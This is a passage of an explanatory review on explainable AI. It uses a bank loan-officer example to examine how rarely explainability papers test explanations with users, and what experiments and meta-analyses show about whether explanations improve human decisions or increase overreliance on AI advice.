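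Even if the bank solved all these technical problems, the loan officer would still have to decide what to do. She would know for certain the correct shares for debt and tenure, and that an ordinary job tenure would have brought the score to 50.

The loan officer may know that the customer is a nurse who has just moved to a better-paid post at another hospital. The explanation confirms that the model counted the customer's short time in the job against her. It doesn't show whether the model should have done so, since an explanation can accurately describe a bad rule. To judge that, the officer would want to know how often people who change jobs for higher pay repay their loans, and how often the model is wrong about applicants this close to the cut-off. The officer also needs to know whether the bank allows her to override the score, and who is responsible if the customer then defaults. Only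 experiments with users can establish whether explanations lead people to better decisions.

An explanation of the refusal might help the customer spot a mistake, such as the wrong starting date for her job. But it wouldn't tell her where to send the correction, how long she has, or whether the person who reads it has the authority to change the result. The bank could accurately explain every refusal and still have no appeals process.

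The regulator would learn even less from the customer's file. Each refusal might have a faithful explanation that mentions only debt and job tenure, while the bank refuses women far more often than men because more women have recently returned to work after having children. The regulator would find this pattern only by comparing how often the bank refuses each group.

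## How much research stays with the algorithm, and why?

Researchers can find out whether an explanation helps loan officers only by giving it to them and recording what they do with it. Three teams have measured what share of papers on explainability include such an experiment, called a user study, and found 0.7%, 11% and 22%. The figures differ so much because the teams searched different sets of papers in different ways, and the lowest is probably the least reliable.

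### Three counts of user studies

The 0.7% figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a professional librarian designing a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. The search returned 18,254 papers with a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning" in the title or abstract, or that used the term "XAI". Only 253 also contained a phrase suggesting that people had evaluated something. Three readers scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic and found some kind of human study in 128.

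The result depends heavily on the list of phrases. A paper was counted among the 253 only if it had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list leaves out "user study", the usual name for this kind of work. The search would miss an abstract that said only that the researchers "ran a user study with 40 loan officers".

Many abstracts don't mention people, even when the paper describes a test with them. The screeners for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) therefore kept papers whose abstracts didn't mention a user study if they reported something like user satisfaction or claimed to make a model easier for users to interpret. They kept 1,346 of more than 8,000 papers for a full reading. Many of those probably had no user study, but reviewers would hardly take on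 so much reading if abstracts reliably showed which papers had one.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found a user study in 22% of them. While 58% measured the quality of explanations numerically, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. The field became more rigorous over the period, mostly through tests that did not involve people. Numerical tests became slightly more common and purely anecdotal papers rarer, but the share with user studies stayed at about 20%.

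Moshkovitz and colleagues got the 11% figure by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. The papers came from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly in 2023 and 2024, although the detailed results also include ICLR 2025. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method as their main contribution, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, and only 11% as formally defining explainability. These results suggest that research can concentrate on the algorithm without being very precise about what an explanation of it should achieve.

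| Count | Which papers | How the team found user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable or transparent AI, from any field | Keyword search, then three readers per paper | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 about explainability, from three machine-learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from twelve computer science conferences | Human readers | 22% |

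Suh and colleagues' search must have missed a great many papers with user studies. It found 128 in all of Scopus, while the samples of Nauta and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues together contain more than 130, from only twelve conferences. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is about 69 papers and Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11% is about 65, with no overlap because the two samples cover different years.

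Suh and colleagues' denominator is also very broad. It would include a policy essay on transparent AI, or a paper by a biologist who used an explanation method to look for genes, and neither needs a user study. They concede this about scientific uses but think such papers are a small minority. They also argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten user studies, the true share would be only 7%. That is a fair defence of their general conclusion, and 7% is not far below what Moshkovitz and colleagues found, but it does little to justify quoting 0.7%.

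The gap between 22% and 11% is more likely due to the choice of conferences than to a decline in user studies. When Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the same questions on small samples from two other conferences in 2025, they found user studies in 19% of papers from CVPR (computer vision) and 20% from ACL (language). Both conferences were among Nauta and colleagues' twelve. The three machine-learning conferences also publish a lot of work on the inside of models, much of which is not aimed at users. Of the 617 papers, 31% were about concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability (some were about both).

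The 11% figure is also uncertain, because Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the language model's answers. They agreed with 22 of them (88%), but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 70%. They drew the 25 at random from all 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies. However, the model was presumably more accurate than average on the user-study question, which is easier than deciding whether a paper is "primarily" about theory. If it had wrongly identified a user study in 12% of papers, its total would have exceeded 11% even if no paper had included one.

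### What the studies and the explanations are like

Counting user studies doesn't measure their quality, and Suh and colleagues were unimpressed by many of the 128 they found. Thirteen did not report their number of participants, and some had only two or three experts. Many relied on students, even where the intended users were doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

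Studies with the intended users are rarer still. Of the papers with user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, 23% involved experts in the relevant field, which is about 16 of all 312 papers. By this measure, someone like the loan officer tests about one in twenty new methods when researchers first publish them.

Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, looked at the explanations themselves. They began with 165 reports on explainable AI, of which only 11 described experiments with people, and selected 34 systems whose papers showed machine-generated explanations. They scored each system on a seven-level scale for how well its explanations support a user trying to make sense of the AI. The loan examples in the table are illustrations, and the last column tallies the scores they list for each system.

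| Level | What the user gets | In the loan example | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Features | What the AI looked at | Debt and job tenure counted most | 9 |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Similar applicants who repaid, as it predicted | 3 |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Applicants it approved who then defaulted | 2 |
| 4. Reasoning | How it decides | The rule that combines debt and tenure | 6 |
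| 5. Diagnosis | Why it got cases wrong | It misjudges people who change jobs for better pay, because it ignores the reason for the change | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | What would change the result | With an ordinary job tenure, the score would be 50 | 12 |
| 7. Adaptation | A way to correct the AI, which improves its explanations in turn | The officer marks a job change as a promotion, and the system adjusts | 2 |

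By this tally, 14 of the 34 systems reached the top two levels, although Hoffman and colleagues put the number at 11 in their conclusion. They see this as progress and note that five of the higher-scoring papers dated from 2020 or later. Afroogh and colleagues cite the same analysis as evidence that most explainable systems give shallow explanations, and 20 of the 34 did score at level 4 or below.

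The scale is rather generous at the top because it scores each system by its best feature, and offering counterfactuals was usually enough for level 6. One level 6 system tells a loan applicant that a higher income would have led to an offer, which may well be useful but doesn't involve any exploration by the applicant.

Afroogh and colleagues also treat interactive adaptation's status as the largest contributor to users' understanding as a finding, but Hoffman and colleagues did not measure this. Hoffman and colleagues put adaptation at the top of the scale on the basis of cognitive theory, and left open whether higher-level explanations help people understand an AI system better. The scores therefore describe what developers offered users, and only a user study could show what users gained.

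### What the counts leave out

User studies belong mainly to the interaction level, because they concern a person who is using or judging an explanation. Even if every method paper included an excellent user study, the field might still ignore the regulator who wants refusal rates, the manager who has to decide who may override a score, and the customer who never uses the software. The three counts don't measure whether the field ignores these people, and no comparable count of research on organisations, regulation or affected groups has been found.

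The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), which recorded the needs that 58 papers attributed to people who deal with machine-learning models. Twenty-one papers mentioned the need to justify or explain an action based on a model's output, and seven mentioned the need to contest a decision. In lending, for example, the loan officer typically has the first need and the customer the second. The threefold difference is suggestive, but the sample is small and a paper counted even if it mentioned a need only in passing, so we can't conclude that 12% of research deals with contestability.

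Other evidence comes from researchers who looked for something and didn't find it. *Information That Matters* (2024) reports that explainability research had not yet studied in depth the people subject to algorithmic decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a review of work on users, found no studies aimed at people with low literacy, who are among those most likely to struggle with a written explanation. Researchers have some reason to emphasise a gap they are about to fill or want others to fill, but the second finding is specific enough that a single earlier study would refute it.

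The claim that research neglects users is therefore much better documented than the claim that it neglects society. The second claim may well be true, but the evidence so far consists of impressions and small samples.

### Why researchers stay with the model

The most obvious cause is the time and money that user studies take. A deletion test needs only a computer, whereas a study of the bank's model would need loan officers with time to spare, realistic applications and probably an ethics review. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on what they call anecdotal grounds, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. Nauta and colleagues collected similar arguments from the literature. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. Online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk make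 recruitment easier, but critics object to their low pay.

These difficulties can't be the full explanation, because researchers in human-computer interaction face them too and, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues, run user studies more often.

Some researchers object to user studies on principle, because people tend to prefer explanations that are simple and match what they already believe. A user study may therefore score a plausible method above a faithful one. If the bank's network relied on postcodes, loan officers might still prefer an explanation that named missed payments. An automated test is the better tool for measuring faithfulness.

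This objection justifies much of the 56% of papers that claim to test faithfulness, but not the third of papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that relied on anecdotes. A researcher who picks out a few sensible-looking examples is also judging plausibility, and has a stake in the answer. Many numerical tests have a similar flaw. Researchers most often measured how well an explanation matched the model's output and how well it agreed with existing knowledge and beliefs (coherence). They measured correctness, Nauta and colleagues' name for faithfulness, less often.

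Automated tests are also convenient because they produce a score. If one method gets 0.81 on a deletion test and another gets 0.78, the first team can report an improvement. No equivalent score exists for the loan officer. Researchers would have to decide which task to give her, whether success means fewer defaults, fairer refusals or quicker decisions, and how long to observe her. Another team would probably choose differently, so the results would be hard to compare. Nauta and colleagues quote the complaint that the results of user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable".

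Conferences may reward methods more than evaluations, but the evidence for this is thin. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to accept problem formulation and evaluation design as contributions in their own right, which implies that many reviewers don't. The share of papers that mainly proposed a new method also stayed between 75% and 80% at all six conference meetings they covered, but this could equally mean that researchers like inventing methods and submit little else. A comparison of acceptance rates for papers with and without user studies would help settle the matter, but neither Moshkovitz and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues offer one.

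### One word for two results

The field's vocabulary makes the imbalance easy to overlook. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) points out that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Each word can describe a property of a model or something that happens in a person's mind, so readers can easily mistake a result about the model for a result about the person.

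Suppose a team develops a new attribution method for credit models and shows that it does better than SHAP on a deletion test. The test shows that the method identifies inputs that matter to the model. The paper's title calls the method "more interpretable", and its introduction mentions loan officers who need to understand their systems. Nobody has lied, but a manager at a bank reads the paper and concludes that her staff will understand refusals better, even though no loan officer has seen the method.

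Suh and colleagues found 109 papers that used phrases about human evaluation but reported no test of the method with people. Many implied or stated that their explanations were obviously understandable because they were short or in ordinary language. Others argued that a model explainable by design needed no human test. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a study of apartment prices whose explanations were lists of features and the output of simple models. They say its researchers merely asserted that these were explanations for users.

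The word "transparency" causes a similar problem in law. In the European Union's AI Act, it covers technical documentation, a system's capabilities, and the information an organisation needs to interpret the system's output and use it properly. A paper about a new attribution method could cite the Act's transparency requirements as its motivation but help meet only a small part of them.

Afroogh and colleagues make the harsher accusation that the ambiguity lets some defenders of explainable AI change their position when challenged. They don't show that anyone does this deliberately, and the confusion would arise even without bad faith. A researcher who understands the model well may honestly find an explanation clear and have little reason to doubt that others will too.

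Explainability researchers have been reminded to consider users. Afroogh and colleagues trace the field's growth to a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in 2016 with users' trust as a central aim. Two years later, *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) described users as "barely represented in the literature" and predicted that failing to satisfy them would be the most likely cause of another "AI winter", a collapse of investment like the one in the 1980s. That collapse has not happened, because companies have found plenty of customers for systems that hardly anyone understands. The commercial pressure to correct the imbalance was therefore weaker than the prediction implied.

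### What practitioners ask for

Researchers might also concentrate on the model because that is what the people who use their methods want. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 people with experience of explainability methods offers some support. When asked who their explanations were for, 62% named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% named experts in other fields, and 29% named non-experts (they could choose more than one). Only three of the 34 mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal.

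The same people had trouble using explanations outside the technical team. Fifteen of them, or 44%, found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and 38% had difficulty fitting the methods into their existing work. Only four had run a user study to check whether their explanations were correct. Another eight either had not checked at all or had assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

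They chose methods mostly for practical reasons. About half said their method was easy to implement or well documented, nearly as many said it was popular, and only 29% said rigorous research supported it. A year spent writing good software and a clear manual might therefore attract more users to a method than a year spent on careful user studies.

The survey is a weak guide to industry because 71% of the 34 respondents in its main group were academics and only 18% worked for companies. That group also excludes nine respondents who used only models that are interpretable by design. Seven of those nine said their approach had helped significantly, compared with 44% of the main group. Nine people are too few to establish that interpretable models work better, but excluding them means the main results cover only people who had already chosen to explain a model after the fact.

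*AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a Mozilla Foundation survey, comes closer to commercial practice. It gathered answers from 59 people who build AI systems and work on their transparency, seven of them in interviews. Their main motive for transparency work was to debug models and make them more accurate. Legal compliance and audits came last among twelve motives. One interviewee said that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. The builders shared little about how their systems were designed or might affect society, apart from information about biased data.

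Only 19 of the 52 people who took the Mozilla survey finished it, and many of its percentages are based on fewer than 20 answers. But the sample probably makes builders look more attentive to transparency than they are, since Mozilla sought out people who already worked on it. If even they rarely thought about auditors or the public, their colleagues are unlikely to have done so more often. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky expected the AI Act, then still a draft, to make compliance a stronger motive.

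Both surveys suggest that research on the algorithm serves a real demand for debugging tools. Neither survey was designed to cover the people affected by AI decisions, so the loan customer doesn't appear in either. These people could hardly create demand for explanation methods anyway, since they don't choose the software.

### Is it a division of labour?

Machine-learning researchers can reasonably reply that they are good at mathematics and programming, and that other people are better at running experiments with users. A low share of user studies at NeurIPS may be no more alarming than a low share of clinical trials in a chemistry journal.

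Some research does look beyond the algorithm. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, searched eight databases and found 100 articles with user studies of explanations in systems such as search engines and recommenders. They credit researchers in human-computer interaction with many of the studies in the wider field. Moshkovitz and colleagues left human-computer interaction conferences out of their count, and Nauta and colleagues' twelve conferences don't include the main one, CHI. Both counts therefore describe the work of computer scientists who build methods, not everything known about explanations. Suh and colleagues searched more widely, but they had not yet examined whether the human studies they found were concentrated at conferences like CHI.

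Testing with people can also come too early. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from human-computer interaction that early user studies may lead researchers to drop a good idea or promote a poor one. They also describe a scheme by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, which distinguishes tests with experts on real tasks, tests with laypeople on simplified tasks, and automated tests with no people at all. Doshi-Velez and Kim think automated tests can be the right choice for an immature method, but work best once user studies have shown that people can interpret that general type of model.

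Suh and colleagues criticize the field by comparing it with medicine, where a pharmaceutical company would never sell a drug without clinical trials, however convincing the biology. But the comparison also partly supports researchers who work only on algorithms, since the chemist who discovers a drug doesn't run the trials and isn't faulted for it. That division of labor works because a regulator prevents the company from selling the drug until somebody has run the trials.

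Explanation methods have no such checkpoint. Anyone can download one as soon as its developers publish the code, and the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey mostly chose theirs because it was convenient or popular. Few of them ran user studies. When developers leave testing to someone else and adopters don't wait for the results, the testing can easily go undone.

The two sides don't always study the same thing, either. Some user studies rely on a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a person secretly plays the AI. The healthcare review excluded studies with simulated AI because real models and explanation methods have limitations that a simulation may not reproduce. If researchers showed loan officers tidy explanations written by a person, they might learn a good deal about how officers read explanations, but not whether officers could cope with an attribution that changes when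 the bank picks a different baseline.

Researchers could not test every method with people, and they should not try. If 77% of the 617 papers proposed a new method, that makes about 475 methods from three conferences in roughly two years, and most will probably never be used by a bank. A fairer measure would be the share of widely used methods that have been tested with the people who rely on them. The field would look better by that measure, because researchers have tested the popular Shapley-based methods with fraud analysts. That share can't be calculated from the three counts, which cover papers rather than methods.

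The reply also depends on what a paper claims. A researcher who says that a method predicts how a model reacts to changed inputs can leave the study of users to others. However, a claim that the method helps loan officers understand refusals is about the loan officers, and the paper should present it as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

At the social level, computer scientists would have to share the work with lawyers, sociologists and people who study organisations. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which compares explainability research with the AI Act, acknowledges much progress on the concerns of ordinary users but says that more interdisciplinary work on the people affected is "sorely needed". It is hard to tell from the counts how much of that work exists in other fields. A legal scholar who studies how banks handle appeals against automated refusals, for example, might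 never use the term "XAI" and so would not be counted.

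## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Explanations often make people more willing to follow an AI system's advice, even when the advice is wrong. On average, people make only slightly better decisions with explained advice than with the same advice unexplained. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice with or without an explanation, and answers again. These experiments measure whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls "utility".

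### Two measures of reliance

Suppose the bank gives each loan officer in one group the files of 100 old loans and asks her to say which customers repaid, which the bank already knows. She judges each file herself, then sees the model's prediction and can change her answer. A second group does the same, but also sees an explanation with each prediction.

The first answer matters because without it nobody could tell whether the officer followed the model or already agreed with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this procedure from older research on how people use advice. They set aside the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, and define two measures for the rest:

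- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong person and a right AI in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right person and a wrong AI in which the person holds firm.

A low AI reliance score means that people ignore good advice, while a low self-reliance score means that they rely too much on the AI and give up correct answers for wrong ones. Someone who judged advice perfectly would score 100% on both.

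Now suppose the officer and the model are both right about 50 of the loans and both wrong about 10. Only the model is right about another 30, and only the officer is right about the last 10. Working alone, the officer would get 60 right and the model would get 80. The figures in the table hold if she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
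|---|---|---|
| Only the model is right (30 loans): she switches | 24 | 27 |
| Only she is right (10 loans): she holds firm | 4 | 1 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 10% |
| Disagreements in which she sides with the model (of 40) | 30 | 36 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 78 |

With explanations, she follows the model more often but gets no more loans right. She gets three more right where the model was right and three fewer where it was wrong. With or without explanations, she would have done better to accept every recommendation without reading anything, which would have gotten 80 loans right.

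Her number of correct decisions is

50 + 30 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance)

A 10-point rise in AI reliance therefore offsets a 30-point fall in self-reliance, because loans that only the model gets right are three times as common as loans that only the officer gets right. If the AI is much better than the person, an explanation that encourages blind trust can even raise accuracy. Beating the model is harder, because the officer would have to get more than 30 of the 40 disagreements right. She would reach 81 correct decisions overall, enough to beat it, if she switched in 27 of the 30 cases where the model is right and kept her own answer in 4 of the 10 where she is right, but she would need some way of telling good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the person with advice does better than both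 the person alone and the AI alone, and the officer does not meet that standard with or without explanations.

### What people do with an explanation

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Everyone saw a program's verdict on 16 reviews, and half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most, a form of feature attribution. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance was 72% without them and 69% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

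Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people who saw highlights did not simply follow the program more often, because their self-reliance did not drop significantly. That conclusion is too confident, since by the study's own test statistic the true drop could plausibly have been as large as ten points. People who saw highlights ended up 56% accurate, compared with 54% for those who did not, in a task where guessing gives 50%.

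The program was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it got half of them wrong. This is a sensible way to observe how people react to bad advice, but someone who followed every verdict would have scored 50% in the experiment and about 86% on ordinary reviews.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a pattern like the loan officer's. Explanations with similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant but imprecise. The fall in relative self-reliance, for instance, could have been anywhere from 1% to 25%.

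Language models can write explanations that are far more persuasive than a few highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive.

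*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice based on several types of data, found a more favourable result. It measured the share of decisions in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this share slightly, by 2.1 percentage points when people got one combined verdict and by 3.8 points when they got a separate verdict for each type of data. They did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice.

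### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting details for the answers, and the researchers did not assume that they reflected how a model had reached those answers.

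Participants saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so the experiment measured how often they agreed with Theta instead of how often they switched. The last column of the table averages their accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
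| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The scores are low because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is what a bank would want from an explanation.

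People seem to have been unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Among those who saw a wrong answer and no sources, 65% wanted to ask one if they got no explanation, compared with 28% if they did.

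The ranking in the last column depends on how often Theta is wrong. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get 72% of answers correct with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. The two would tie if the chatbot were right about 75% of the time. Explanations may therefore look better as models improve, even if people still accept about four in five of the wrong answers. An average would hide this problem, which could matter a great deal to a customer whose loan the bank refused by mistake.

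### Showing the steps

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested a more thorough kind of transparency in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*. They asked 233 people to check ten claims with the help of a system built on language models, which split each claim into three smaller ones and looked up documents for each. The system's final verdict was right for seven of the ten claims. Everyone answered before and after seeing its advice, but the four groups differed in how much information they received and how much work they had to do.

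| What people saw or did | Correct | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the verdict only | 71% | 60% | 73% |
| Also saw the system's steps and its answer to each | 67% | 54% | 47% |
| Also worked through the steps themselves first | 66% | 48% | 65% |
| Also rated how useful each document was | 62% | 52% | 46% |

The group that saw the least did best, about matching the system's 70%. The differences in AI reliance could be due to chance, but the fall in self-reliance from 73% to 47% was statistically significant. People who could see the steps behind a wrong verdict were more likely to switch to it from a correct answer.

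Working through the steps first seems to have undone much of this damage. He and colleagues also say that it can work better than seeing only the verdict when the advice is misleading, but their results for individual claims only weakly support this. On the three claims with wrong advice, people who worked through the steps were right 34% of the time on average, the same as people who saw only the verdict. They did better on one of the claims (26% against 9%) and worse on another (15% against 33%). Each person's self-reliance score is also very rough because it is based on only three wrong verdicts.

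### Pooling the experiments

Single experiments differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared their results using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, putting experiments with different scoring systems on the same scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

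Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment with several tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues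 think that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations may be least useful to the people who most need help, because someone who can't recognise a fake review probably can't recognise a bad reason for calling it fake.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked more directly at explanations by combining 27 articles. People who received explained advice did better than people who received no help, but much of that benefit may come from the advice itself. The extra gain from explanations was small when compared with unexplained advice, in studies with 7,706 participants. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly from one another. Haag also found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true average may be smaller.

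Explanations can help in some conditions even when their average effect is near zero. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

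The idea is plausible, because people who find out when the AI was wrong can learn what its explanations look like in those cases. But the evidence is limited. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback, and their average could be zero or slightly negative (−0.18 to 0.48). None of the 74 papers varied the feedback, so those with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors in the original analysis and found the same pattern, but call their results "by no means definitive".

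Loan officers get very poor feedback on their decisions. They may wait years to learn whether a customer defaults, and they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If Berger and colleagues are right, banks should let officers practise on old loans with known outcomes before showing them explanations.

### The cost of checking

Someone who receives advice can accept it, ignore it or check it, and checking takes effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, describes research in which people weigh this effort against the value of a correct answer. For example, people are less likely to rely blindly on AI when they might send an unprofessional email to their boss than when judging the sentiment of a tweet.

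A check is worth making if

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that the check reveals it) × (cost of the mistake) > cost of the check

Suppose the bank's model is wrong about one loan in five, a check would reveal half of those mistakes, and the officer would spend an hour to avoid one. The check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes of her time. She would not spend 20 minutes trying to reach the customer's employer, but she would open a payslip if the screen linked to it. By this account, an explanation improves decisions when it makes a check quick enough to be worth doing.

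An explanation can make some checks faster but not others. If the screen shows that the customer's short time in her job counted against her, the officer can look straight at the starting date and may find a typing error. But the explanation doesn't help the officer find out any faster whether people who change jobs for better pay, like the nurse, repay their loans.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. Theta's links mostly led to accurate pages, even when its answer was wrong, so a click could reveal the mistake. When a wrong answer came with sources but no explanation, 28% of people clicked on at least one source, and agreement was ten points lower than when a wrong answer came with neither. Adding an explanation reversed most of that drop, perhaps because people who already had a convincing reason saw less need to check.

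The easiest way for readers to check an answer is to look for contradictions in its explanation, because this requires no other source. One of Theta's wrong answers said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would have this clue for fewer of the mistakes that remain.

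The fact-checking experiment is harder to explain this way. The system's steps broke a complicated claim into parts that people could check separately, yet people who saw the steps followed wrong advice more often. A list of steps may look as though someone has already done the checking. Reading it also takes effort, and the group that had to rate every document reported a significantly higher mental load than the others. People have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes nearly as much effort as answering the original question.

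### Explaining at the right moment

In most experiments, participants see an explanation every time or never. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) instead varied the explanations according to the user's trust. With help from a simulated AI, laypeople each answered 30 science questions and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from their symptoms. After each case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. The AI gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was high.

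This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Those are the best cases, from experiments with only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition, but they are much larger than the gains from most ordinary explanations. An argument against the advice may work because it gives a trusting user something specific to check. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but they did not help people who trusted the AI too little. Raees and Papangelis likewise list methods that make people think before accepting advice as having a positive influence, and feature-based and example-based explanations as having "no effect".

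A bank could not easily copy the method. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about their trust after every case, and their estimates were not accurate enough when they inferred trust from behaviour alone. A loan officer would soon tire of rating her trust after every application, and she would not get the immediate feedback that every participant received.

### Small stakes, few experts and rival measures

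Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, He and colleagues paid 5 pence, and Srinivasan and Thomason paid doctors 10 cents for each correct diagnosis of a fictional patient. If people weigh the value of a correct answer against the effort of checking, such small payments probably encourage overreliance, and people may be more careful when a mistake would hurt someone. But an officer with forty files to clear by the end of the day may check less than a paid volunteer. Workplace experiments could settle this, though user studies are rare even in the laboratory.

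Few studies test explanations on experts, also. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 31 evaluations of medical systems, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but often added to their mental load and did not match how they reasoned about patients. Studies of this size can help developers find problems with a display, but they are probably too small to detect the gain of two to four percentage points that explanations gave in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

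Expertise does not seem to remove the problem. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Attributions also did not make the fraud analysts mentioned earlier more accurate.

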